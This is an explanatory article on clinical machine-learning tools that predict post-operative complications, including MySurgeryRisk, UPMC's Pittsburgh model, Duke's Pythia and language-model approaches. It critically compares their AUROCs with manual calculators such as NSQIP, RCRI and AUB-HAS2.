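The software collects what the hospital recorded during the year before the operation, including diagnoses, procedures, medicines, laboratory results and insurance status. It also uses the patient's zip code to look up census data on the neighbourhood and calculate the distance to the hospital. The census data are only a rough guide to one person's circumstances, since a wealthy patient in a poor area gets the same values as everyone else there.

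The next step is to clean the records, which contain typing errors, such as a creatinine of 180 where someone meant 1.80, and faulty measurements. *Building an automated, machine learning-enabled platform for predicting post-operative complications* (Balch, Ruppert and colleagues, 2023) describes software that replaces the highest and lowest 1% of laboratory results with random values from a less extreme part of the range. This removes many errors, but it also makes correct extreme results look less extreme, and those may belong to some of the sickest patients.

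The software then turns the cleaned data into inputs, or "features", for the model. It groups medicines into drug classes and combines diagnosis codes into the Charlson index, a weighted count of long-term illnesses. For the first version, the team also sorted 1,536 procedure codes into 187 groups by part of the body and type of operation. The model could then use data from similar procedures to estimate the risk of a rare one, much as the NSQIP calculator adjusts estimates for rare procedures towards the average.

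Surgeons and zip codes need different treatment because there are hundreds of them and they have no natural order. MySurgeryRisk gives each one a number for each complication:

value = log (share of the operations with the complication ÷ share of the operations without it)

Datta, Loftus and colleagues (2019), in *Added Value of Intraoperative Data for Predicting Postoperative Complications*, give the example of a surgeon who performed 6% of the operations that led to wound complications and 8% of those that did not. The surgeon's value is log (0.06 ÷ 0.08), or −0.29 with natural logarithms. It is negative because this surgeon's patients had wound complications less often than average.

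A low value could mean that the surgeon is skilled, takes easier cases, or was lucky. The 520 surgeons in the first cohort performed an average of 99 operations each, and 3% of patients developed a blood clot in a vein. That is about three clots per surgeon, too few to judge any one surgeon reliably.

After these steps, the first version estimated the risk of eight complications with generalised additive models. These extend logistic regression by replacing each fixed weight with a curve, so that a very low sodium level and a very high one can both raise the risk. A random forest then used the eight risks to estimate the chance of death at five points up to two years after surgery. A random forest fits many decision trees, each to a different random sample of patients, and combines their predictions. In the 2022 study, which compared both methods for every outcome, random forests did slightly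 better overall.

Surgeons see the result on a web page or, since the 2022 version, in a phone app. The first version drew a circle with a slice for each complication, red for high risk and green for low. It also listed the three features that contributed most to each risk. The team chose cut-offs that maximised the sum of sensitivity and specificity. The cut-off was 3% for blood clots and 35% for acute kidney injury, so a 4% risk of a clot would appear in red and a 30% risk of kidney injury in green. The colours show whether a risk is high for that complication, but a surgeon who looked only at the colours could easily misread them.

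### How well MySurgeryRisk performed

The first study tested its models on patients from the same years as the training patients, and AUROCs for the eight complications ranged from 0.82 for wound complications to 0.94 for more than 48 hours on a ventilator. The 2022 study was a harder test because it used later operations. With 135 inputs, its random forests had AUROCs from 0.78 for wound complications to 0.91 for prolonged ventilation, and 0.84 for death within 30 days.

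Ren and colleagues also tested versions with 55 and 101 inputs, and adding inputs made surprisingly little difference. Going from 55 to 135 inputs raised the AUROC by at most 0.02, and for wound complications it stayed at 0.78. The version with 101 inputs scored only 0.71 for wound complications, so the choice of inputs seems to matter more than the number.

The record also grows during the operation. When Datta and colleagues added blood pressure, blood loss, ventilator settings and other data from the operating room, the AUROC for death in hospital rose from 0.87 to 0.93. The updated prediction could help staff decide where a patient should go after surgery, but it comes too late to help them decide whether to operate.

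*MySurgeryRisk Model Predictions of Postoperative Complications and Mortality* (Ren, Adiyeke and colleagues, 2026) describes the newest version, which covers 14 health care institutions in Florida. The team used 508,097 hospital stays between 2012 and 2023 and switched to gradient-boosted trees. They reduced the inputs from 137 to 99, partly because some were not available at every hospital. They also dropped surgeon identity and zip code, which would have made the model harder to use elsewhere. Smoking status, which the NSQIP calculator includes, was dropped because hospitals did not record it routinely.

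AUROCs on the most recent fifth of the operations ranged from 0.92 for acute kidney injury to 0.95 for death in hospital. But only 4% of the patients the model flagged as at high risk of death died, because deaths were rare. The type of procedure was the most important input for all four outcomes, and the clinician's specialty was usually second.

Ren and colleagues also added surgeon identity back to the model. It became one of the most important inputs, and the top one for kidney injury, but the model's performance hardly changed. They interpret its importance as a sign of how much a surgeon's skill and experience affect recovery. That may be true, but the result is weak evidence for it, because the predictions should have improved if surgeon identity added much new information. It may largely have replaced information that the model already had from the procedure and the specialty.

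### When a missing test carries information

No patient has had every test, so every record has gaps. Users of the NSQIP calculator fill these gaps with the default answer, usually "No". MySurgeryRisk fills a missing laboratory value with the mean of other patients' values in its first version and the median in later ones. For categorical inputs, it treats "missing" as its own category.

Some tree-based methods can use records with missing values without filling them in. XGBoost, the boosted-tree software that the 2026 version uses, can learn which branch to choose for patients who lack the value tested at a split in a tree. During training, it tries sending all of these patients down each branch in turn and keeps the choice that gives the smaller error.

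For example, lactate is a substance that builds up in the blood when tissues lack oxygen. These are invented figures for 1,000 patients before surgery:

| Lactate result | Patients | Deaths | Death rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Not measured | 900 | 9 | 1% |
| Normal | 60 | 3 | 5% |
| High | 40 | 10 | 25% |

Suppose a tree splits patients by whether their lactate is high. If the software groups untested patients with those who had normal results, the death rate is 1.25% in that branch and 25% in the other. If it groups them with those who had high results, the rates are 5% and 2%. The first grouping separates patients by risk much better, so the software would keep it. Later trees can separate the untested patients from those with normal results.

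Separating a normal lactate result from a missing one is useful because patients with a normal result died five times as often as patients with no result. Doctors tend to order this blood test when something worries them, such as a patient's grey skin or confusion, and that worry may appear nowhere else in the data. A missing test can therefore mean that a doctor looked at the patient and saw no reason for it.

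Filling the gaps with the median would hide this difference. In the example, the median result is normal, so the 900 untested patients would look the same as the 60 who had a normal result. MySurgeryRisk probably loses some information this way. Its 2026 version uses software that can handle missing values, but the team filled in the missing laboratory values first.

A model that learns from missing tests can become inaccurate when ordering habits change, even if the patients are exactly as ill as before. Suppose the hospital in the example starts to measure lactate in everyone. The 900 low-risk patients will now have results, most of them normal. If we assume for simplicity that all of them are normal, the model, which has learned that a normal result means a 5% risk, predicts 48 deaths among the 960 patients with normal results when only 12 will die. If the hospital instead stops measuring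 lactate, the model gives everyone a 1% risk and predicts 10 deaths when 22 will die.

When a patient moves between hospitals, test results from the first may not reach the second's records, so a very sick patient can look like someone who never needed those tests. Ren and colleagues found that their models were less reliable for patients from other facilities, and suggest that clinical details get lost when records move. They plan to retrain the models every year, which should help with gradual changes in practice but could leave a sudden change uncorrected for months.

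### What free text adds

Notes are the largest part of many records and the hardest to turn into features. *Preoperative prediction model for risk of readmission after total joint replacement surgery* collected notes from the 120 days before surgery was scheduled, an average of about 23 per case. After cleaning, they came to about 37,000 characters, or very roughly 6,000 words. The Florida team added clinical text to its dataset only in autumn 2022.

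Even a simple method can extract useful information from text. In *Multimodal machine learning for predicting perioperative safety indicators in spinal surgery* (2025), Mani, Scharfenberger and colleagues studied 1,898 patients at four centres. They trained boosted trees on ordinary data fields alone and on the same fields plus words from each patient's history, medicines and problem list. Adding the text raised the AUROCs for a long stay, another operation and intensive care from 0.77–0.78 to 0.83–0.90.

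The most useful terms included bone infection in the spine and cancer that had spread there. These are often the reason for the operation, which is information the NSQIP calculator also lacks. The gain is large, but only about 150 to 200 patients had each outcome, so a bigger study might find a smaller gain.

In *The Foundational Capabilities of Large Language Models in Predicting Postoperative Risks* (2024; published in *npj Digital Medicine* in 2025), Alba, Xue and colleagues studied notes from 84,875 operations at Barnes-Jewish Hospital in St Louis between 2018 and 2021. Language models, which learn from large amounts of text to predict words, converted the notes into lists of numbers that reflect their meaning. Boosted trees then used those numbers to predict six outcomes: death within 30 days, pneumonia, acute kidney injury, delirium, blood clots in the deep veins, and blood clots in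 the lungs.

The team tested three language models and trained each in stages. The table shows the largest gain that any of the three achieved for each outcome.

| Stage | What the language model learned from | Gain in AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| Ready-made | Medical articles or intensive care notes | – |
| Self-supervised fine-tuning | The surgical notes, by predicting hidden or next words | 0.006 (kidney injury) to 0.032 (clot in the lungs) over ready-made |
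| Fine-tuning with one outcome | The notes, plus whether each patient had that outcome | A further 0.004 (delirium) to 0.018 (clot in the lungs) |
| Fine-tuning with all outcomes | The notes, plus all six outcomes at once | 0.008 (kidney injury) to 0.036 (clot in the lungs) over self-supervised |

The final stage, which the team calls a foundation model, worked best. Learning several outcomes together may help because complications often occur together, so the model can learn about a rare one partly from examples of the others. But the largest gains were for clots in the lungs, which only 287 patients had, so those gains are the least certain.

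The study's headline result is a much larger gain in AUROC, of up to 0.383, over older ways of turning words into numbers. This compares the best ready-made language model, which scored 0.862 for predicting death, with the weakest older method, which scored 0.479, slightly worse than guessing. The best older method, GloVe, scored 0.818, so the gain over it was a worthwhile but much smaller 0.044. According to WashU's *Foundation AI model predicts postoperative risks from clinical notes*, the new model also found 39 more of every 100 patients with complications than older text methods did. A comparison with GloVe would probably give a much smaller number.

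*Perioperative Risk Stratification with AI-Powered Chatbots*, a 2026 review, reports that language models performed similarly overall to the NSQIP calculator, with AUROCs from 0.74 to 0.87. Their accuracy and F1 score, which combines sensitivity and positive predictive value, were as good or better. The calculator's sensitivity was 8.4 percentage points higher on average, so the language models would miss about eight more of every 100 patients who had a complication. The gap was widest for rare complications.

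The calculator's higher sensitivity does not necessarily mean that it had better information, because sensitivity depends on the cut-off. With a lower cut-off, the language models would identify more of these patients but also produce more false alarms. At the cut-offs used, though, the calculator did better for a hospital that wants to miss as few complications as possible.

It is surprising that the language models came so close, because each note was a single sentence, averaging 8.9 words and mostly about the planned operation. These notes were too short to be the detailed personal histories that WashU's account describes. The result fits better with the Florida finding that the type of procedure is the strongest predictor, and it suggests that a language model can learn a lot from a short description of an operation. It doesn't show how much a model could learn from the 6,000 words of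 notes that some patients have.

Chen, Ruan and Chen (2025), in *Predicting 30-Day Postoperative Mortality and American Society of Anesthesiologists Physical Status*, gave a language model longer notes from a hospital in Taiwan, consisting of the anaesthetist's assessment before surgery and summaries of up to five earlier hospital stays. The model was LLaMA 3.1-8B, which is small by current standards. They included nine example cases and relevant passages from an anaesthesia textbook in each prompt, instead of training the model on the hospital's outcomes.

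In the test group of 4,899 patients, 96 died. The language model flagged 290 patients, including 90 of those who died. The team also trained boosted trees on ordinary data fields such as laboratory values and vital signs. One version flagged 432 patients, including 79 who died, and another flagged 61, including 35 who died. The language model identified more of the patients who died than the first version did, with fewer false alarms. Its AUROC of 0.957 was about the same as that of the boosted trees, so its advantage was mainly among the patients with the highest predicted risks.

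The language model did much worse without the examples or the textbook, finding only 54 of the 96 deaths and flagging nearly half of all patients. The study left out 93,688 of the 118,274 eligible patients because their surgery came after every discharge date on file, so the remaining patients may not be typical. Chen and colleagues did not compare the language model with the NSQIP calculator.

### How each model counts complications

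Training a model also requires data on which patients had complications. The NSQIP registry uses trained reviewers and follows patients for 30 days, whereas record-based models often use hospital billing codes, and many include only complications that occurred before discharge. Half of the patients in the first MySurgeryRisk study left hospital within about a week, and complications that appeared at home after that would usually not count.

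Billing codes can be poor evidence of a complication. In *A comparison of clinical registry versus administrative claims data*, Lawson, Louie and colleagues (2012) matched NSQIP registry data on 117,752 patients with hospital claims to Medicare, the US insurance programme mainly for older people. Depending on the complication, the claims included only 27% to 78% of the cases in the registry. False-positive rates were 48% to 84%, which seems to mean that about half or more of the complications in the claims were not in the registry.

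Other studies support this, though not for every complication. In *Unexpected discrepancies in hospital administrative databases*, a study of 1,909 thyroid operations in France, hospital codes recorded nerve damage in 2.4% of patients, while systematic checks found it in 6.7%. But *Postoperative Myocardial Infarction in Administrative Data vs Clinical Registry (2017)* found that billing data and the NSQIP registry each identified 81% of heart attacks after surgery. Heart attacks have clear tests and usually lead to treatment, so coders may be less likely to miss them.

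Record-based models also use sources other than codes. The first MySurgeryRisk study used codes for outcomes such as sepsis and heart complications, exact times for intensive care and ventilation, and state and federal records for deaths. Alba and colleagues used codes for pneumonia and clots, blood tests for kidney injury, and nurses' assessments for delirium.

Blood tests can pick up cases of kidney injury that the registry misses. In the first MySurgeryRisk study, 39% of patients had acute kidney injury, while only 0.6% of patients in the 2013 NSQIP study had kidney failure. MySurgeryRisk's Florida patients were sicker, but most of the gap probably comes from the definitions. Bihorac and colleagues counted small rises in creatinine under a newer international definition, and they say the registry's older definition misses many cases. If one tool gives a patient a 1% risk and the other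 gives 30%, they may be predicting two different conditions with similar names.

Wrong codes also distort a model's AUROC. Suppose a model's true AUROC for pneumonia is 0.90, but half of the patients with a pneumonia code never had pneumonia and received the code at random. The model does no better than guessing for these patients, so its measured AUROC is about 0.5 × 0.90 + 0.5 × 0.50, or 0.70.

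Coding errors can also make a model look more accurate than it is. Sicker patients stay longer and receive more codes, both correct and incorrect, so a model can score well by predicting who will get a code. A high AUROC on coded outcomes therefore does not prove that a model predicts the complications themselves.

Deaths are easier to count, but studies still differ in which ones they include:

| Study | Which deaths count | Death rate | AUROC |
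|---|---|---|---|
| NSQIP calculator, 2013 | Within 30 days, in hospital or at home | 1.3% | 0.94 |
| MySurgeryRisk, 2019 | Within a month, including deaths in public records | 3.4% | 0.83 |
| MySurgeryRisk, 2022 | Within 30 days | 1.9% | 0.84 |
| MySurgeryRisk, 2026 | Before leaving hospital | 0.8% | 0.95 |
| Alba and colleagues, best ready-made model | Within 30 days | 2.0% | 0.86 |
| Chen and colleagues | In hospital within 30 days, or left in critical condition | 2.0% | 0.96 |

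The figures in the last column don't give a fair ranking of the models because they also depend on which patients were tested. MySurgeryRisk's figure rose from 0.84 in 2022 to 0.95 in 2026, but both the model and the patients had changed. In the 2022 test, 28.5% of patients spent more than 48 hours in intensive care, while in the 2026 test only 10% went to intensive care at all. The newer study probably included many more low-risk operations, which make it easier to rank patients by their risk of death.

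The two studies also counted deaths differently. A patient who goes home and dies on day 20 counts as a death in the 2022 study but as a survivor in the 2026 one. Such deaths may be harder to predict than deaths in intensive care soon after a major operation. The table cannot show how much of the improvement came from the model, or whether MySurgeryRisk beats the NSQIP calculator. To compare the tools, researchers would need to run both on the same patients and count the same outcomes.

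### What the record leaves out

The health record may leave out some of what matters most before surgery. Frailty, a loss of strength and physical reserve that makes recovery harder, is hard to detect from blood tests and diagnosis codes. Two patients with the same diagnoses can differ greatly in how fast they walk or whether they can get out of a chair without help. Unless someone measures and records these differences, a model can only estimate frailty from indirect signs such as age, weight loss or repeated admissions.

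The NSQIP calculator has a small advantage here because its questions about independence and ASA class require someone to judge the patient's condition. A model that reads the record can use these judgements only if staff enter them before it runs.

Notes may help fill this gap. *Large language models enable prognostic stratification of cancer patients*, a study of lung and colon cancer, used language models to extract details such as physical condition from doctors' notes. Adding these details to cancer stage improved survival predictions. A surgeon's or physiotherapist's note could contain the same kind of detail, though the study did not examine surgical risk.

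The health record may also lack records of care from other hospitals and from before the period the software covers. The invented patient's heart attack happened four years ago. MySurgeryRisk uses data from the year before surgery, so it would include the heart attack only if someone had entered it again during that year. A doctor filling in the RCRI could ask her about earlier heart attacks.

Surgeons also notice things they never write down. In the 2022 MySurgeryRisk study, surgeons estimated risks for 100 of their own cases before seeing the model's predictions. Their AUROC was 0.92 for a long stay in intensive care, compared with the model's 0.86, and 0.78 for kidney injury, compared with the model's 0.66. Neither difference was statistically significant in such a small sample. The model was clearly better at predicting blood clots, with an AUROC of 0.92 compared with the surgeons' 0.60.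 The surgeons and the model may have been using partly different information, so combining their predictions could work better than using either alone.

Neither kind of tool usually predicts long-term function or quality of life. The NSQIP calculator covers only the first 30 days, and the outcome closest to function that it predicts is discharge to a nursing or rehabilitation facility. The first version of MySurgeryRisk made predictions up to two years ahead, but the long-range ones covered only survival. The woman with bowel cancer may care more about whether she can still live alone next year. Hospitals rarely record that routinely, so developers have few past cases to train a model on.

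## Do learned models rank patients better than the manual calculators?

In the few studies that ran both kinds of tool on the same patients, learned models usually ranked patients better than the manual calculators did. The difference was large for the RCRI and smaller for the NSQIP calculator. But the learned model's developers usually ran the comparison themselves, and most tested the model where they had trained it. When one team tested every tool at an outside hospital, no learned model clearly beat the best manual score.

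### The Pittsburgh model

The largest of these models comes from UPMC, a health system of more than 40 hospitals linked to the University of Pittsburgh. Mahajan and colleagues developed it with data on 1,271,208 operations at 20 of the hospitals between December 2012 and May 2019, then tested it on 206,353 patients due to have surgery over the following year.

The model uses 368 variables, which become 3,067 inputs once software splits lists such as diagnoses into separate yes-or-no entries. Four lists supply 2,850 of the inputs:

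- the 1,000 most common diagnoses from office visits in the 60 days before surgery
- the 1,000 most common procedures from the year before surgery
- 778 classes of medicine that doctors prescribed in the 180 days before surgery
- visits to 72 kinds of specialist in the 60 days before surgery.

The other inputs include the planned operation, the type of anaesthesia, age, test results and information about the patient's neighbourhood. The model uses only the latest result of each test, so it would not capture the rise in creatinine in the hypothetical bowel cancer patient.

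Gradient-boosted trees use these inputs to predict the risk of death within 30 days of surgery, and the risk of either death or a major adverse cardiac or cerebrovascular event (MACCE), such as a heart attack or stroke, in the same period. For death, the AUROC was 0.972 on the training data, 0.946 on the fifth of operations that the team had held back, and 0.956 on the later patients. For death or MACCE, it was 0.899 on the held-back operations.

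During the year-long test, the team hid the predictions from clinicians so the predictions couldn't affect patients' care. That makes 0.956 a stronger result than most in this field. But the team included every operation that involved an anaesthesia service, even those under local anaesthetic, and such a mixed group is easier to rank. The team left patients who had never seen a UPMC doctor before out of the data used to build the model; their records would have been thin. It acknowledges that it may have missed deaths and complications among patients who went elsewhere for later care.

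Mahajan and colleagues used SHAP values to measure how much each input contributed to each prediction. Age mattered most. A low level of albumin, a blood protein, raised the predicted risk of death, and a missing magnesium result lowered it.

### What a flag from the Pittsburgh model means

Using its held-back data, the team chose a cut-off that flagged the 10% of patients with the highest predicted risk. It probably used the same cut-off in the year-long test, where the model flagged 9.5% of patients.

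| | Died within 30 days | Survived | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 2,148 | 17,550 | 19,698 |
| Not flagged | 369 | 186,286 | 186,655 |
| Total | 2,517 | 203,836 | 206,353 |

The model flagged 85% of the patients who died. About 11% of flagged patients died (2,148 of 19,698), roughly nine times the average risk of 1.2%. For each flagged patient who died, about eight survived. About one in 500 unflagged patients died.

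Mahajan and colleagues also report that 99.8% of unflagged patients survived. That figure is high largely because 98.8% of all the patients survived, which is what a tool that flagged nobody would have scored on the same measure.

The 11% is an average across flagged patients, who ranged from just above the cut-off to close to death before surgery. A surgeon discussing consent would need the patient's own percentage, not the flag. The flag may be enough for a hospital deciding whom to send to a preoperative clinic, provided the clinic has room for the flagged patients. The model produced about 54 flags a day across the health system.

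### The Pittsburgh model against the NSQIP calculator

To compare the two tools, the team randomly chose 902 of the 2,901 patients who came for surgery at UPMC Presbyterian, a large referral hospital, between April and June 2021. Three researchers read these patients' records and entered the information into the NSQIP calculator. The team limited the sample because of the work this involved.

The learned model had an AUROC of 0.945 for predicting death within 30 days, compared with 0.897 for the calculator. The difference of 0.048 was statistically significant (95% confidence interval 0.005 to 0.091, p = 0.03), but the true gain could be close to zero or nearly twice the measured one.

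UPMC Presbyterian also belongs to the system that trained the model, so the model had learned from that system's coding habits, test ordering and mix of patients. The NSQIP calculator draws on data from hundreds of hospitals across the country. The model's advantage is fair for UPMC, since its doctors would use a local model, but another hospital could not count on the same gain. Mahajan and colleagues had not yet tested the model outside UPMC when they published.

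The calculator may also have been at a disadvantage because the researchers had to find information about breathlessness and independence in the record, whereas a surgeon would normally ask the patient. The article does not say whether the three researchers knew which patients had died. The calculator probably still used logistic regression in 2021, so the result may not apply to the current version.

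Mahajan and colleagues also report that the learned model had much better specificity, at 0.87 compared with 0.68. This is weaker evidence than the AUROC, because the two tools seem to have used cut-offs of different strictness. The article's text gives neither the sensitivities nor the number of deaths among the 902 patients, but its other figures allow a rough estimate:

| | Pittsburgh model | NSQIP calculator |
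|---|---|---|
| Specificity (reported) | 0.87 | 0.68 |
| Positive predictive value (reported) | 0.15 | 0.08 |
| Survivors flagged (estimated) | 113 | 278 |
| Deaths flagged (estimated) | 20 | 24 |
| Share of all patients flagged (estimated) | 15% | 33% |

The calculator flagged about twice as many patients as the learned model, and it seems to have flagged about four more of the patients who died. A tool that flags more people will nearly always have lower specificity. To show that the learned model was better at a particular cut-off, the team would have needed to set both tools to flag the same share of the patients who died, then compare the number of false alarms.

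The total number of deaths is harder to estimate. It must be at least about 24, and the reported accuracy figures (0.85 and 0.69) fit a total of about 35. But if 35 patients died, the learned model missed about 15 of them and ranked each of them below every survivor it flagged. Even if it ranked every other pair of patients correctly, its AUROC could be at most about 0.944, slightly below the reported 0.945. At least one of the published figures is therefore probably slightly wrong.

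With only 24 to 35 deaths, the AUROC would change by 0.03 to 0.04, most of the difference between the tools, if one patient who died moved from the bottom of the ranking to the top. That case is extreme, but it shows how much the result depends on a few people. The Pittsburgh model probably ranked these patients better than the calculator, but the size of its lead is much less certain.

### Duke's Pythia

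An earlier comparison with the NSQIP calculator was even smaller. *Development and validation of machine learning models to identify high-risk surgical patients* (Corey, Kashyap and colleagues, 2018) describes Pythia, a Duke University data system that collects surgical patients' health records. The team used it to build models for 14 outcomes from 99,755 procedures between January 2014 and January 2017. On the most recent 11,500 procedures, the chosen models had AUROCs of 0.84 for any complication and 0.92 for death within 30 days.

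Pythia used lasso regression, a form of logistic regression that drops inputs that add little. The team turned its models into an online calculator with nine fields, which clinicians filled in by hand during the pilot. At that stage, Pythia was therefore a manual calculator with a formula learned from health records, although the team planned to automate it.

For the comparison, Corey and colleagues typed the details of 75 Duke patients into both calculators. Only 0.5% of Duke's surgical patients died, so the team deliberately included more deaths, which made up 16% of the sample. Pythia had an AUROC of 0.79 and the NSQIP calculator 0.67. The published percentages match these counts exactly:

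| | Pythia | NSQIP calculator |
|---|---|---|
| Deaths flagged, out of 12 | 11 | 9 |
| Survivors flagged, out of 63 | 26 | 28 |
| Total flagged | 37 | 37 |

Both tools flagged the same number of patients here, which makes the comparison fairer than the one in Pittsburgh. But their results differ by only two deaths, and Corey and colleagues acknowledge that answering the question requires a larger sample.

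The extra deaths also make the flags look more informative than they would be in practice. About 30% of the patients Pythia flagged died. If 0.5% of all patients died, as in Duke's full data, the same sensitivity and specificity would mean that about 1% of flagged patients died.

A larger test at Duke compared Pythia with a manual checklist that doctors had used to pick out older patients who were, for example, taking more than five medicines, had several illnesses or had recently lost weight. Among 5,734 procedures in patients over 65, the checklist flagged 3,102 and Pythia flagged 1,933. Pythia still caught slightly more of the complications (77% compared with 73%), and 38% of its flagged patients had one, compared with 22% for the checklist. This is better evidence than the test on 75 patients, though a simple checklist is easier to beat than the NSQIP calculator.

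Mahajan and colleagues criticise Pythia for needing data from the operation itself, which would make it unsuitable for flagging patients beforehand. The criticism has some merit, because one of Pythia's inputs is the number of procedure codes that staff recorded for the operation. If a surgeon finds an unexpected problem and has to perform more procedures, that number goes up, and the predicted risk might too. But a clinician could enter the planned procedures instead, so the tool would still work before surgery, though perhaps less accurately than in the published tests.

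Their other main criticism is that Pythia can't handle missing data. The Duke team did drop 31% of the procedures in its database because of incomplete records, which most often lacked a list of medicines. Patients with incomplete records may differ from the rest, and a hospital would want predictions for them too.

The Pittsburgh article also gives Pythia's AUROC for death as 0.813, which makes the Pittsburgh model look far better. This seems to be a mistake, because the Duke article reports an AUROC of 0.916 for Pythia and 0.813 for another team's regression model.

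### Comparisons with the RCRI

Software can calculate an RCRI score from a health record, so researchers can compare it with a learned model in thousands of patients without entering data by hand. Kwun, Ahn and colleagues (2025) made this comparison in *Developing a Machine Learning Model for Predicting 30-Day Major Adverse Cardiac*, using the records of 46,225 people aged 65 or over who had non-emergency surgery, other than heart surgery, at Seoul National University Bundang Hospital in South Korea. Within 30 days, 4.9% died or had a heart attack, cardiac arrest or shock, heart failure or a stroke.

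The inputs were earlier diagnoses, medicines, the type of surgery and 16 routine blood tests. The team trained five kinds of model on three quarters of the patients and tested them on the rest. All five beat the RCRI. The random forest, which the team preferred, had an AUROC of 0.897, compared with 0.704 for the RCRI.

This gap is about four times as wide as the one in Pittsburgh, but the RCRI is a much simpler tool and predicts only heart complications. It also produces only a handful of different scores. Two patients with the same score count as a half-right pair in the AUROC, so a tool with many ties can't reach a very high AUROC.

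Past diagnoses seem to have been essential to the learned models. When Kwun and colleagues removed them, the models did about as well as the RCRI or slightly worse. Most of the RCRI's six items are past diagnoses, which may explain how such a short list can match a model that uses data on many blood tests and medicines.

The team also tested its models on 396,424 patients at a second hospital, Asan Medical Center, where the random forest's AUROC was 0.817. The article's summary gives this figure alongside the RCRI's 0.704, which comes from the first hospital. Patients at Asan may have been harder to rank with any tool, so without an RCRI result from there, we can't tell how much of its lead over the RCRI the random forest kept at Asan.

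*Fully automated, deep learning, cardiac CT-based multimodal network for cardiovascular risk stratification* (2026) tested a model that used CT scans of the heart's arteries, which few health records contain. The study followed 639 patients who had the scan before planned surgery. Software read the scans automatically and combined the findings with each patient's age, sex and illnesses. The model's AUROC for major cardiac events was 0.82, which was 0.22 higher than the RCRI's.

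The scan probably accounts for much of the lead over the RCRI. Software that graded only the narrowing of the arteries had an AUROC of 0.69, about the same as human readers. The study included just 45 patients with events, and the confidence interval for the lead runs from 0.05 to 0.46. Most surgical patients never have this scan, so even a large gain would apply only to those whose doctors had already ordered one.

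### When the manual tool is stronger

The RCRI is easy to outperform, and comparing learned models with a stronger manual score can change the result. Erdoğan, Yeşil and colleagues (2026), in *External Validation of Clinical Risk Scores and Machine Learning Models*, trained ten machine-learning models on 707 patients at one hospital in Istanbul and tested them, unchanged, on 378 patients at another. The outcome was death, cardiac arrest, heart attack or unstable angina, stroke, or heart failure within 30 days.

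The team compared the models with the ASA class, the RCRI and AUB-HAS2, a newer heart risk score from the American University of Beirut. AUB-HAS2 takes account of age, anaemia, heart disease, heart symptoms, emergency surgery and surgery on blood vessels. These were the results at the outside hospital, where 38 patients had an event:

| Tool | AUROC | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Naive Bayes (best learned model) | 0.738 | 0.668–0.804 |
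| Gradient boosting (second-best learned model) | 0.707 | 0.623–0.783 |
| AUB-HAS2 | 0.690 | 0.625–0.753 |
| ASA class | 0.644 | 0.560–0.725 |
| RCRI | 0.583 | 0.493–0.678 |

Five of the ten learned models scored higher than AUB-HAS2 and five scored lower. None of the differences was statistically significant. The best model, naive Bayes, is a simple method that treats each input as a separate piece of evidence. It led AUB-HAS2 by 0.048, the same as the Pittsburgh model's lead over the NSQIP calculator, but here the p-value was 0.24. Picking the best of ten models after seeing the results also exaggerates its lead.

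Several of the models beat the RCRI. Across both hospitals, 53% of patients had no RCRI points and 35% had one, so the RCRI gave both patients the same score in about a third of the pairs that count towards its AUROC.

The study fairly tests how well the models transfer to a new hospital, but it is poorly suited to showing what learned models can do at their best. Only 27 of the training patients had an event, which is very few for a flexible model to learn from. To keep the models stable, the team limited them to nine basic variables, which did not include emergency surgery. This omission probably mattered because about half of the patients at the outside hospital had emergency surgery, compared with 16% at the training hospital, and events were more common after emergencies. AUB-HAS2 includes emergency surgery, so it used helpful information that the learned models lacked.

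With only 38 events, the study can't show that AUB-HAS2 is as good as the learned models either, as Erdoğan and colleagues note. At a 10% cut-off, the best learned model had a higher net benefit than AUB-HAS2, equivalent to about two more true alarms per 100 patients with no more false alarms.

Results are also close in heart surgery, which has its own manual calculators. *The Role of the Cardiothoracic Surgeon in the Age of AI*, a 2026 review, describes a boosted-tree model that predicted death with an AUROC of 0.808, compared with 0.795 for the Society of Thoracic Surgeons calculator, a difference that was not statistically significant. In another study in the review, a deep-learning model reached 0.834 and did significantly better than EuroSCORE II, the main European calculator. The review calls the gains modest but consistent. Both calculators are specific to heart patients, so they may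 already include many of the details that matter most.

*Perioperative Risk Stratification with AI-Powered Chatbots* reports that language models that read short surgical notes also performed about as well as the NSQIP calculator overall.

### Comparisons that are not like for like

Some studies give the learned model information that is not yet available when the manual tool is used. *Are machine learning models superior to logistic regression models*, a 2026 study of deaths after hip fracture surgery, reports an AUROC of 0.865 for boosted trees and 0.749 for an existing calculator. But the boosted trees made their predictions after surgery, while the calculator uses only what doctors know beforehand, so the later information may explain some of the gap.

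*Development and multicenter validation of a machine learning model* (2026) has a similar problem. Its model predicts cardiac arrest in older patients partly from blood pressure and other measurements taken during the operation, but the study compares it with the ASA class and the RCRI, which are both scored before surgery. Even if the model outperformed those tools, it would not help decide whether to operate.

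A comparison can also favour a model when it uses data from the hospital where the model was developed. PreOpNet, a deep-learning model, uses electrocardiograms to predict deaths. Its developers tested it on patients from outside hospitals, where its AUROC for death was 0.83, but they compared it with another tool only on data from the hospital where they had developed it. *Perioperative risk scores*, a 2024 review, criticises this because it put the other tool at a disadvantage. The Korean comparison with the RCRI has the same weakness.

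### The direct comparisons side by side

The table leaves out the comparisons that were not like for like, and the heart surgery studies.

| Study | Patients tested | Events | Outcome within 30 days | Learned model's AUROC | Manual tool's AUROC | Who built the winner | Where the test took place |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Corey and colleagues, 2018 | 75 | 12 | Death | 0.79 | NSQIP calculator: 0.67 | The study team | Duke, which supplied the training data |
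| Mahajan and colleagues, 2023 | 902 | Roughly 24 to 35 (estimated) | Death | 0.945 | NSQIP calculator: 0.897 | The study team | A hospital in the system that supplied the training data |
| Kwun and colleagues, 2025 | 11,555 | 4.9% of the full group of 46,225 | MACCE, including death | 0.897 | RCRI: 0.704 | The study team | The hospital that supplied the training data |
| Heart CT study, 2026 | 639 | 45 | Major cardiac events | 0.82 | RCRI: about 0.60 | The study team | The study's own patients |
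| Erdoğan and colleagues, 2026 | 378 | 38 | Major cardiac events, stroke or death | 0.738 (best of ten) | AUB-HAS2: 0.690; RCRI: 0.583 | No clear winner over AUB-HAS2 | A hospital that supplied no training data |

The learned model has the higher AUROC in every row of the table. In four of the five studies, though, the team that ran the comparison had also built the learned model, and none of those four comparisons used an independent hospital. Teams also have less reason to publish when their new model does worse than a free web calculator, so the table may make learned models look better than they are.

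The learned models led the RCRI by around 0.2 in the Korean and heart CT studies, and led the NSQIP calculator in Pittsburgh and AUB-HAS2 in Istanbul by about 0.05. These gaps are not strictly comparable because the patients and outcomes differed, but a hospital that now relies on the RCRI probably has more to gain from a learned model than one that already uses the NSQIP calculator.

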